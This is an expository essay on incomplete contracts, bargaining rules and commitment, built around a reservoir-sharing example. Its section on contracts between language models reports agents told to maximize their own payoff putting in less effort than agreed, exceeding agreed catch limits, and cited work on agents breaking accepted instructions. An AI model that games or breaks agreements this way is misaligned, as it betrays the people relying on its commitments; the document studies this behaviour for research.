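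In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) traces his work on incomplete contracts to the summer of 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman asked why a firm would buy another firm rather than sign a contract with it. They concluded that because contracts leave things out, it matters who has the right to decide what the contract doesn't cover. They called this the residual control right, and argued that owning an asset means having this right over it.

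Hart's example is a power plant next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term contract for coal, but they can't foresee which impurity will matter in ten years. If ash turns out to matter, the contract may entitle the mine's owner to supply high-ash coal, and he can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. A plant owner who expects this may build at an equal distance from several mines, even though transporting the coal costs more. She could avoid the problem by buying the mine, but then its manager would have less reason to look for improvements, because she could take some of the gains.

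Alice owns the reservoir's gates. If the contract doesn't cover the situation, or if nobody can prove which season it was, the water stays at whatever level she chooses. Bob may therefore plant a crop that needs less water, even if a more water-intensive crop would have earned him more under a contract he could rely on.

### Contracting on payoffs instead of circumstances

A shared concept seems to help most with describing circumstances in advance. But Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that failing to describe them need not leave the parties worse off. Parties who can't foresee the physical circumstances may still be able to foresee their possible payoffs and the probability of each. They can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later, provided each has a reason to do so truthfully.

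Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate how a contract can supply such a reason. A buyer and a seller both know the quality of a good, but a court can't judge it. The good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and they want the price to equal its value. They agree to the following procedure:

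1. The buyer announces the quality. He pays 14 if he announces "high", or 10 if he announces "low" and the seller doesn't challenge him.
2. If she challenges him, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6.
3. If he buys it, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the quality is high and the buyer announces "low". If the seller challenges him, he will buy, since 14 − 6 = 8 is better than an even chance of a good worth 14. She then gets 15 instead of 10, so she will challenge him, and he ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 when he would have got 0 by telling the truth. If the quality is low, he would refuse to buy after a challenge, because 10 − 6 = 4 is worse than an even chance of 10. The challenge would leave the seller with 5 − 9 = −4, so she accepts his announcement.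 The court only has to check what the two of them said and paid.

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, stressed that this result concerns only whether the parties can describe circumstances in advance. They may still be worse off if a court cannot verify something. He also conceded that real people may not be able to forecast their payoffs so well.

One reply to Maskin and Tirole was that the parties might renegotiate. The seller's fine has to go to an outsider, because if the buyer received it, he would have a reason to make justified challenges fail. But just before she pays it, both of them would rather share the money. Maskin reports that Ilya Segal, and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999), described cases in which parties who can't rule out renegotiation do no better with such a procedure than with no contract. He answered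 that the fine could be a fair gamble between the two parties. A seller who dislikes risk would still want to avoid it, but the buyer would gain nothing from it on average.

Aghion and colleagues raised a problem that matters more for natural latents. Suppose the seller's information about the quality is wrong about 1 time in 100 and the buyer's 1 time in 10,000. If the seller expects the buyer to be truthful and he announces "low", she trusts his information over her own. Even if hers indicates high quality, she gives high quality a probability of only about 0.5%, so she doesn't challenge him. A buyer who knows the quality is high can therefore get the good for 10. So truthful announcements can't be an equilibrium in which neither of them randomizes, however small the errors are.

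Under Maskin and Tirole's theorem, Alice and Bob don't need a shared description of the season when they sign the contract, but they must both know the season when they carry it out. A latent that is only approximately redundant falls short of this, because each gauge leaves some doubt about the season and about what the other gauge shows. The procedure could still work at the reservoir. Aghion and colleagues show that some arbitrarily small errors undermine it, not that all do, and their example depends on the buyer being much better informed than the seller. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, questions how wide a range of errors they allowed, and considers only errors that leave each party best informed about their own preferences.

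### Terms that a third party can read

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* doesn't discuss contracts, but its redundancy condition suggests a way to choose terms. Alice and Bob can each read a redundant latent from their own gauge, and so can a court if its own observation determines the latent. Before signing, Alice can calculate how much uncertainty each party's observations would leave about a proposed term. They would leave little about the season, but if she proposed "a wet season with a west wind at the dam", Bob would have to take her word for the wind.

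The court needs evidence as well as the concept. A judge in a distant city could understand "wet season" and still not know which seasons were wet. Suppose the judge can read a third gauge at the mill that is also wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other two. If the contract assigns the water according to the mill's gauge, Alice and Bob no longer gain anything by misreporting theirs. If the judge can read all three gauges and goes with the majority, she will be wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens in about 3 seasons in 10,000.

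Without a third gauge, Alice has to rely on her own model. By Wentworth and Lorell's bound, somebody who knew Bob's latent could misjudge her season at most about 8% of the time, so she should allow for up to 1.6 mismatches on average in a 20-season contract. The two gauges disagree in 2% of seasons, or 0.4 times in 20 seasons. She can conclude from the bound that the term will usually work, but it overstates the number of conflicts she should expect.

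### Borderline seasons and hidden actions

These averages don't show where the conflicts occur. Suppose each gauge shows the amount of rain on a scale from 0 to 1, every amount is equally likely, and a season is wet if the amount is above 0.5. Each gauge is off by up to 0.05 in either direction, and all errors in that range are equally likely. We calculate that the gauges fall on opposite sides of 0.5 in 3.3% of seasons. In all of those seasons the true amount is within 0.05 of 0.5, so the gauges never disagree about whether a very wet or very dry season was wet.

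Each party also gains by choosing which reading to report when the season is near the line. Honest readings can differ by up to 0.1, so if Alice sees Bob's reading before she reports her own, she can claim any amount within 0.1 of his and he can't prove her wrong. She will call the season wet whenever his gauge reads between 0.4 and 0.5, which is 10% of the time. If she were honest, she would contradict his reading this way only 1.7% of the time. Sharing the concept doesn't restrain her, because she knows exactly where the line is and how far she can stretch her reading.

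More precise terms don't remove the problem. Suppose the contract has ten grades of season instead of two, and the amount Alice releases falls from 5 units to 0 in nine equal steps. Honest readings now give different grades in 30% of seasons instead of 3.3%, but each conflict is over 0.56 units instead of 5, so the average amount in dispute is still 0.17 units a season.

*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a theory of why contracts have so few grades. Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry found that even tiny drafting costs make a vague contract the best choice, because the number of distinctions drafters must spell out grows with the square of the number of grades. The cost of proving a breach doesn't have this effect, since a party pays it only for what actually happens. Rinehart suggests that AI could make contracts more precise by making drafting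 cheap, but that proving a breach would remain difficult.

Some promises concern actions that the other party can't see. Suppose Alice promises to maintain the gates. She knows whether she did, but Bob sees only whether they jam, which can also happen by bad luck. Even if Alice and Bob mean the same thing by "maintain", his observations don't determine whether she did it, so the redundancy condition fails.

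Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They represent a contract's language as a way of sorting possible circumstances into groups, and the contract must apply the same rule throughout each group. A group is "incontractible" if no single choice of actions is best in every circumstance it contains. They prove that when such groups exist, self-interested agents will fall short of the best joint outcome under any contract in that language. But the proof assumes that in some of these circumstances no best joint outcome is an equilibrium under the contract, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. A shared concept helps when a court can also apply it, because the contract can then put wet and dry seasons in separate groups. The contract still can't separate seasons by whether Alice maintained the gates.

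### Contracts between language models

Huang and colleagues also tested how contracts work between AI agents. They had pairs of language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating pays only if the other player cooperates too. Each player also chose a high or low level of effort, which a contract couldn't cover. The players had no contract, a prose contract that nobody enforced, or a contract that another model turned into code and a computer enforced. Some agents received instructions to maximize their own payoff, some to maximize the group's total, and some neither. The table shows the average score, out of 100, for reaching the best joint outcome across five models, including GPT-5.4:

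| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced prose | Enforced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, neither | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, group total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt, own payoff | 15.1 | 16.7 | 32.1 |
| Stag Hunt, neither | 28.1 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Stag Hunt, group total | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

Enforcement gave limited help to agents trying to maximize their own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 82% of the time under enforced contracts but still scored only about 40, because they put in less effort. When Huang and colleagues removed the choice of effort, the gap between these agents and those maximizing the group's total fell from 60 points to a statistically insignificant 16. An enforced contract between Alice and Bob can likewise shift cheating to whatever the contract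 doesn't cover.

The agents with neither instruction did about as well or better when nobody enforced the contract. They seem to have kept their agreements anyway, perhaps because language models learn to follow the text in front of them. We can't assume the same of agents with something to gain by cheating, since an unenforced contract raised the payoff maximizers' score in the Stag Hunt by less than 2 points. The nearly perfect scores for the group's total are also less impressive than they look, because the instruction nearly gives the agents the answer.

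In a second experiment, groups of agents fished from a shared pond. Enforced contracts didn't increase the total catch, even when the fish reproduced at a fixed rate that the contract could have taken into account. The agents set catch limits that were too cautious, and they renegotiated inefficient contracts in only 12.2% of the rounds in which they could have improved them. Payoff maximizers tried to exceed the limit in 28.2% of rounds when the contract was enforced and in 38.7% when it wasn't.

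Huang and colleagues thought that the models translated the agents' prose agreements into code well, but had no measure of how faithfully the code matched the prose. Enforcement by code works only if the model that writes the code understands the terms as the parties do. The researchers took inspiration from Ricardian contracts, in which code carries out the agreement but a court can go back to the human-language text when there is a dispute.

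Schiavone's *Use Your Words* tested something closer to a promise: written contracts that nobody enforced. Two versions of Google's Gemini negotiated the contracts and reached an agreement every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard version cooperated only with a contract, while the reasoning version cooperated without one. In a three-player game where players could take turns collecting money in pairs, agents with a contract settled on the simpler plan of collecting it one at a time and earned 25 to 30 points out of a possible 40. The study ran each game only three times and had no formal way to check whether the agents kept to their contracts.

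Earlier work avoided the problem of wording contracts. In experiments by Haupt and colleagues, described by Schiavone, agents trained by trial and error used ready-made contracts that transferred reward for particular actions. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, instead has each agent propose a contract and selects one by approval voting.

None of these experiments tests what happens when agents apply a term differently. Every agent received the same description of the game, so the agents had no grounds to disagree about whether somebody had defected. A test closer to Alice and Bob's situation would give each agent its own unreliable gauge, have the agents write a contract that depends on the season, and count how often they disagree about which season it was.

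### Contracts that complete a group's preferences

Wentworth had earlier used financial markets as an example of a system that nobody can exploit but that has no single score for outcomes. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that such a system will tend to develop a single score, because its members can all gain by signing contracts with each other.

In their example, two people, John and David, have to share a pizza. They receive a series of offers to swap their current pizza for one with a different topping, and either can veto a swap. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Both would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but one of them would veto any swap to or from anchovy.

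No single scale can represent these preferences. If refusing to swap in either direction meant that two toppings were equally good, mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni, so mushroom would be as good as pepperoni. But they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

John and David can do better with a contract. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of swap came up more often than the other, one of them might lose out, so when they sign, they draw lots to decide whether each promise applies. They set the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The contract's only effect is then that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni.

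For example, take the essay's payoffs and suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The chance of anchovy stays the same if John's promise always applies and David's applies with a probability of 7 in 9. The last column shows what happens if David breaks his promise after John has kept his.

| Topping | David's payoff | John's payoff | No contract | Both keep the contract | David breaks it |
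|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract raises each person's average payoff by 0.048.

Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that a random contract of this kind can make a group's members better off whenever the group prefers one option to another but won't swap either for some third option. If no such trio exists, a single scale can represent the group's preferences. They conclude that the group has a reason to keep signing contracts until it behaves like a single agent with a single scale. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof.

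The argument depends on the contract being binding. Once John has let a mushroom pizza become an anchovy one, David would rather veto the swap to pepperoni. If nothing stops him, his average payoff is 0.104 higher than without a contract, and John's is 0.064 lower. John would expect this and refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell treat signing a contract, committing in advance and changing one's own preferences as alternative ways to reach the same result. If the agents are parts of a single system, a designer or a training process could change their preferences. Alice and Bob are separate agents, so each needs some other reason to expect the other to keep the contract.

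Wentworth and Lorell also assume that John and David agree about which offers are likely to come up. If they disagreed, there might be no odds that suited both of them, although they could then gain by betting against each other. Shared predictions therefore help them agree on a contract in a way that shared names for the toppings don't.

Even if John and David agree about the offers and any contract they sign is binding, more than one contract would benefit both. If David's promise always applied, instead of 7 times in 9, John's gain would rise from 0.048 to 0.080 and David's would fall to 0.032. Both would still be better off than without a contract, but they would disagree about which contract to sign.

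## Agreeing on a split

Like John and David, Alice and Bob may prefer different deals, even if they share every concept, know each other's payoffs exactly and can sign a contract that a court will enforce. They still have to choose one of the many deals on the Pareto frontier.

### Two rules for dividing the water

The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. At the reservoir that point is 0 for both, so the product is Alice's payoff times Bob's. It is 25 if they take 5 units each and 24 if one takes 6 and the other 4, and it keeps falling as the split becomes more unequal. The Nash solution is therefore 5 units each.

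Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. It gives the parties gains in proportion to the most that each could get from any deal. This is the rule that Alice favours, and it gives her 6.25 units and Bob 3.75. The table shows how the two solutions change with the amount of water that Bob's fields can use:

| Most that Bob can use | Nash solution (Alice, Bob) | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (Alice, Bob) |
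|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 8 | 5, 5 | 5.56, 4.44 |
| 6 | 5, 5 | 6.25, 3.75 |
| 4 | 6, 4 | 7.14, 2.86 |

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the properties of these rules. Both solutions lie on the frontier, and neither favours a party because of who they are. Both also stay the same if we change the units for measuring one party's payoff. A rule that equalized gains would lack this last property. At the reservoir, it would give Alice and Bob 5 units each, but 6.67 to Alice and 3.33 to Bob if we counted each of Bob's units as 2.

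The rules differ over whether options that nobody chooses should matter. When Bob's limit falls from 10 units to 6, the 5–5 deal is still available, so Nash's solution doesn't move. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with the requirement that nobody should lose when the available deals improve. Suppose Alice and Bob could reach payoffs of 10 and 0, 7.5 each, or 0 and 10, or hold a lottery between any of these. Both rules give 7.5 each. If a new canal then allows a deal worth 10 to Alice and 7 to Bob, the largest product of their payoffs rises from 56.25 to 70. Nash's solution moves to the new deal, and Bob loses half a unit. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both would gain and get about 7.7.

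Each rule rests on a reasonable principle. But if Alice demands the 6.25 that one rule gives her and Bob demands the 5 that the other gives him, their demands add up to 11.25. The deal fails and both get nothing, although either rule would have given each of them at least 3.75.

### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement. They imagine companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on a principle for choosing among deals. In their simplest example, two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert and get nothing if their choices differ. The payoffs are 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to pick the concert gives the largest Nash product, because the average payoffs of 3 and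 1.5 multiply to 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

Stastny and colleagues argue that in a symmetric version, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial rule recommends the coin toss. Normative disagreement therefore arises when the parties' positions differ, as they do at the reservoir because of Bob's limit.

They tested the idea in four repeated games. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, each have a single obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the concert game and a version of the Coin Game in which full cooperation benefits one player more than the other. Some agents played a form of tit for tat. They learned to cooperate in whatever way maximized a chosen welfare function, a formula for scoring outcomes for the group, and punished partners who didn't cooperate that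 way. Others learned with LOLA, a method that accounts for how the other player is learning and has no explicit welfare function.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. Separate LOLA runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs clashed. In the modified Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Every agent had a correct model of the game and knew its partner's rewards, so misunderstanding of the game can't explain these failures.

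The smaller losses between agents with the same welfare function may have another cause, which is that these agents can still settle on different equilibria of the same game. Jesse Clifton, who worked on the study, had described this problem in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*.

Stastny and colleagues improved cooperation by giving each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. When an agent noticed its partner following a different function, it drew a new one from its own set instead of punishing the partner. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no function. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Bob would accept either rule at the reservoir and Alice would accept only Kalai and Smorodinsky's, she would get 6.25 every time. This gives each designer some reason to make their agent less flexible,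 which brings back the coordination failures.

These agents were lookup tables and small neural networks, and they couldn't discuss their principles with each other. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate about which properties a rule should have. Language models can at least have that discussion, but the contract experiments by Huang and colleagues don't show whether it would help. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, which each have one cooperative outcome that both players would accept.

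### When payoffs are private

So far, Alice and Bob have known each other's payoffs. If Bob could hide his and persuade Alice that his fields can use all 10 units, his share under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would rise from 3.75 to 5. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that private payoffs can prevent an efficient deal whatever procedure the parties follow.

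Suppose Alice has one more unit of water, which Bob could buy for money. Each knows what the unit is worth to them and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ideally, Bob would buy the unit whenever he values it more than Alice does. They could each write down a price and trade at the average if Bob's is higher. But if Bob wrote down his true value, Alice would do best to exaggerate hers. If the unit was worth 0.4 to her, she would ask for 0.6. Bob has the same reason to understate his.

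Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game. Alice asks for two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and Bob offers two-thirds of his value plus 1/12. If the unit is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though a price of 0.5 would benefit both.

In this equilibrium they trade only when Bob's value exceeds Alice's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure produces larger gains on average. The probability density of a gap d in Bob's favour is 1 − d, so trading whenever Bob's value is higher would produce an average gain of 1/6, the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1. Trading only when the gap is at least 1/4 produces 9/64, the integral from 1/4 to 1, which is about 84% of the possible gain. The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these have the smallest gains.

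Each party must gain enough from the trade to have no reason to misreport their value. Suppose Bob's value is v and he gets the unit whenever he values it more than Alice does, which happens with probability v. He could pretend that his value was slightly lower, so to keep him honest, his expected gain must rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading. It must therefore be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all his possible values. Alice needs an average gain of 1/6 for the same reason. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to pay them the other 1/6.

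Myerson and Satterthwaite prove a general version of this result, which holds when the parties' values are independent, each value has positive probability density throughout its range, the two ranges overlap, and either party can walk away. The overlap matters because if Bob's lowest possible value were above Alice's highest, a fixed price between the two would always work. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, still treats the theorem as the basic explanation of how private information obstructs deals.

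Lecture notes from Ohio State University explain that the parties can also avoid the problem by sharing ownership. Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of the unit. They report their values, and whoever reports the higher one buys the other's half for a third of that value. A buyer would want to understate the value and a seller to overstate it, but neither knows which they will be when they report. These incentives cancel out, so the unit always goes to whoever values it more.

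A shared vocabulary doesn't remove the problem. Alice already understands what it means for the unit to be worth 0.6 to Bob, but nothing she observes determines his value, so it fails the redundancy condition. Records both can read, such as the market price of Bob's crop, would narrow the range of values she has to consider. If his range no longer overlapped with hers, the theorem would no longer apply.

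### Agreeing on a model of the game

Alice and Bob can also fail to agree when they favour the same rule but model the game differently. Suppose both accept Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, but Alice estimates that Bob's fields can use 6 units, while Bob honestly estimates 8. She claims 6.25 units and he claims 4.44. The deal fails because the claims total 10.69 units, which is more than is available.

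Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes that agents agree on a common model before they bargain. Each agent reports its model, then they combine the reports and apply a solution to the combined model. If Alice and Bob average their estimates, they get a limit of 7 units, which gives Alice 5.88 and Bob 4.12.

Bob could then gain by exaggerating. If he reported 10 instead of 8, the average would be 8 and his share would be 4.44. In Clifton's scheme, agents refuse to combine reports that are too far apart and fall back on what they would have done otherwise. If Alice refuses whenever the estimates differ by more than 3 units, she would reject a report of 10. But honest estimates can also differ by that much, so honest agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model.

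Clifton illustrates the scheme with a game of Chicken, in which each of two agents either yields or presses on, and the worst outcome is that both press on. Each agent sees the payoffs with random errors. When they act on their own estimates, both press on a quarter of the time. Under the scheme, they average their reported payoffs and follow the best equilibrium of the resulting game, so they act on conflicting estimates only if one of them refuses.

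Translation should help most at this stage of bargaining, because averaging two reports makes sense only if both describe the same quantity. If Alice's 6 units are water that the soil absorbs and Bob's 8 are water that leaves his pipes, the average of 7 describes neither. Clifton doesn't discuss how agents would match their terms. Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents could help with this, although they don't discuss bargaining. Suppose the most water Bob's fields can use is a natural latent over past releases and harvests, and both agents make the same predictions about those records. Alice could then be confident that Bob's model had a counterpart to her concept of that amount, though they would still have to find it.

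Safe Pareto improvements are a way of making failed bargaining less harmful for everyone. According to Clifton, they also seem to depend on a common model. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies them for agents that fail to coordinate on one equilibrium.

A common model can still lead to a bad outcome. Two states with private information about their strength may find that war is an equilibrium of the model they share. If both underestimate the chance of a false alarm, they may agree to keep nuclear weapons on a sensitive trigger. Clifton also points out that the agents still need to choose which solution to apply. Once Alice and Bob have agreed that his limit is 6, they still have to choose between 5–5 and 6.25–3.75.

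### Whether agents would converge on fairness

Wentworth expects capable agents to arrive at many of the same concepts. If those concepts included a single idea of fairness, normative disagreement would disappear. A theory of human cooperation called virtual bargaining gives some support to this possibility. Chater (2023) explains in *How could we make a social robot* that people often cooperate without discussing terms, by imagining the deal they would reach if they negotiated. For example, someone at a conference sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures across the room. The colleague works out that the registration desk is in that direction. If Alice and Bob imagined the same negotiation, they could agree on a split without arguing about it.

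The badge example works partly because both people want the newcomer to find the desk. Chater accepts that the theory needs a deeper account of bargaining than game theory now provides. That account would have to explain how agents who each imagine a negotiation separately can reach the same bargain when their interests conflict.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2026), propose that AI systems act on the agreements that the affected people would reach under ideal conditions. Working these out takes a lot of resources, so a system would choose among methods that need fewer, such as following an existing rule, imagining what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulating the negotiation. Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash product as one of several ways to measure the ideal agreement, and mention Kalai and Smorodinsky's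 rule as another. A system that simulated Alice and Bob's negotiation perfectly could therefore recommend either split, depending on which formula its designers had chosen.

Another argument for convergence is that fairness might be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, develops this idea in *Ultimatum Game* (2016). He discusses experiments in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and another accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In these experiments, 85% of proposers offered at least $4. In one set of results, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 20% of $1 offers.

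An equal division of the $10 stands out to many people. But both players could use the whole amount, so the game resembles the reservoir with a limit of 10 units, where the two rules give the same split. A limit of 6 makes the players' positions unequal, and Stastny and colleagues point out that such games may have no natural focal point. Even if every capable mind understood both rules, Alice would still have a reason to prefer the one that gave her 1.25 units more.

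### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents to bargain when they disagree about fairness. An agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can make a binding agreement. Each gets 12 in total if they always cooperate and 8 if they never do. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its partner 14, because otherwise partners would have a reason to offer only that deal. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its partner, because the partner would have done better with the fair deal. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalized this rule by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they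 don't feel exploited.

At the reservoir, Bob thinks a fair split is 5 units each. He could accept a deal in which Alice gets 4.9 units, he gets 4 and 1.1 are wasted. One reader suggested giving each party what the other considers that party's fair share, so Alice would get 5 units and Bob 3.75, with 1.25 wasted. Another objected that Alice would then get 5 units however little she thought Bob deserved, so she would have no reason to treat him well. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making her share shrink slightly as the deal becomes less fair to Bob.

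This proposal requires a deal that is worse for both parties, which may not be on offer. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky suggests that a responder can get the same effect by refusing at random. If Alice demands 6.25 units, take it or leave it, Bob accepts with a probability just under 5/6.25, or 0.8. Her average payoff is then just under 5, so she gains nothing by asking for more than Bob thinks is fair. Yudkowsky gives an example of such a rule:

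chance of acceptance = (5 / Alice's demand)^1.01

| Alice's demand | Chance that Bob accepts | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 83.2% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 6.25 | 79.8% | 4.99 | 2.99 |
| 7.5 | 66.4% | 4.98 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 55.2% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

If Bob always accepted 3.75 units, Alice would have no reason to offer him more, but if he always refused, they would lose the whole deal over an honest disagreement about fairness. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the deal fails about 1 time in 5, so they lose 2 units on average. People in the experiments rejected low offers more often than the rule requires. Proposers who offered $3 out of $10 kept $3.15 on average, but would have kept $4.98 under the rule.

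Alice may apply the same rule to Bob. If she sincerely believes that his fair share is 3.75 and he demands 5, she accepts with a probability just under 0.75. Each gets about 3.75 on average, and the deal fails about 1 time in 4. So the rule reduces the losses from disagreement about fairness but doesn't resolve it. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice.

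The rule also assumes that a refusal ends the talks. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the rule to a range of conflicts, and several readers raised the problem of repeated offers. Suppose Alice demands 6.25 units and, if Bob refuses, offers him 5. She gets 6.25 about 80% of the time and 5 otherwise, which averages 6, so she gains by opening with the unfair demand. Samin replied that Bob could turn down every opening offer and apply the rule only to Alice's last one. But an offer can improve for honest reasons, such as new information about the harvest, and ignoring later offers would lose those deals too.

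Bob must also know how much a refusal would hurt Alice. If she could sell the same 3.75 units to a neighbouring farm on similar terms, his refusal would do her little harm, so he would have to refuse more often to have the same effect. Another reader asked whether Bob should change his idea of fairness if his deals keep failing. Moving towards Alice's idea would reward her for holding out, but never moving could lead to large losses in negotiations over many issues at once.

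Bob also has to carry out his refusals. When the random draw comes out against accepting, he gets 3.75 units if he accepts anyway and nothing if he refuses. If Alice expects him to accept anyway, she will demand 6.25 every time.

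## Making a promise binding

Promises, like Bob's threat to refuse an unfair split, are hard to believe if going back on them pays. Suppose Alice and Bob each promise to clear the stretch of canal that serves the other. Clearing costs whoever does it 1 and benefits the other by 3. They do the work at the same time, out of each other's sight, and will never deal again. They mean exactly the same thing by "clear", and they know each other's payoffs:

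| | Bob clears | Bob doesn't clear |
|---|---|---|
| Alice clears | 2 each | Alice −1, Bob 3 |
| Alice doesn't clear | Alice 3, Bob −1 | 0 each |

This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which clearing is cooperating and not clearing is defecting. If Bob clears, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he doesn't, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning she does better by it whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

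Their promises don't change these payoffs. Even if Alice were certain that Bob would keep his word, she would gain 1 by breaking hers. She also learns nothing from his promise, because he wants her to clear the canal and would promise the same thing whether or not he intended to do his part. When Bob reported how dry his soil was, his interests overlapped with Alice's enough to make a vague report credible.

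Better reasoning doesn't remove the temptation to defect. According to Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that language models with stronger reasoning defect more readily in one-shot games. Agents can also fail to keep a promise because they never had the means to do what they promised. *Empty Commitments* (2026) contrasts language-model agents that make such promises with agents that accept an instruction they could follow and later break it.

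### Enforcement and repetition

An outside enforcer can change the payoffs. If a court fines anyone who doesn't clear the canal, and the fine is 2 units, Alice gets 1 by breaking her promise and 2 by keeping it, as long as Bob keeps his. Any fine above 1 is enough, provided the court can verify a breach and knows what they promised. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises the problem of knowing what was promised for language models that negotiate their own agreements, which could be anything from a few notes on a napkin to computer code.

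*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes enforcing contracts on AI agents that act through software tools by requiring proof, before an operation runs, that it respects the contract. The enforcer doesn't need a model of the agent's reasoning, but the formal description of the tools must cover every relevant change, including changes from outside the system. Covering these changes is easier for a bank transfer than for a canal, which a storm can fill with mud.

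Repeated dealing can also help, as it did with Bob's soil reports. Suppose each party clears the canal every season until it catches the other in a breach, then stops for good. A party that breaches gains 1 immediately but, if caught, loses 2 in every later season. If breaches are always noticed, both parties keep their promises as long as they value each season at least a third as much as the one before it. If only one breach in ten is noticed, they must value it at least five-sixths as much.

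*Conditional Recall* (2025) also notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. A known end date undoes the arrangement. Both players would defect in the last season, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the season before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

### Programs that read one another

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way for players to cooperate in a single encounter. Each player gives a computer a program that will choose an action on the player's behalf, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Both players submit this program:

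*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

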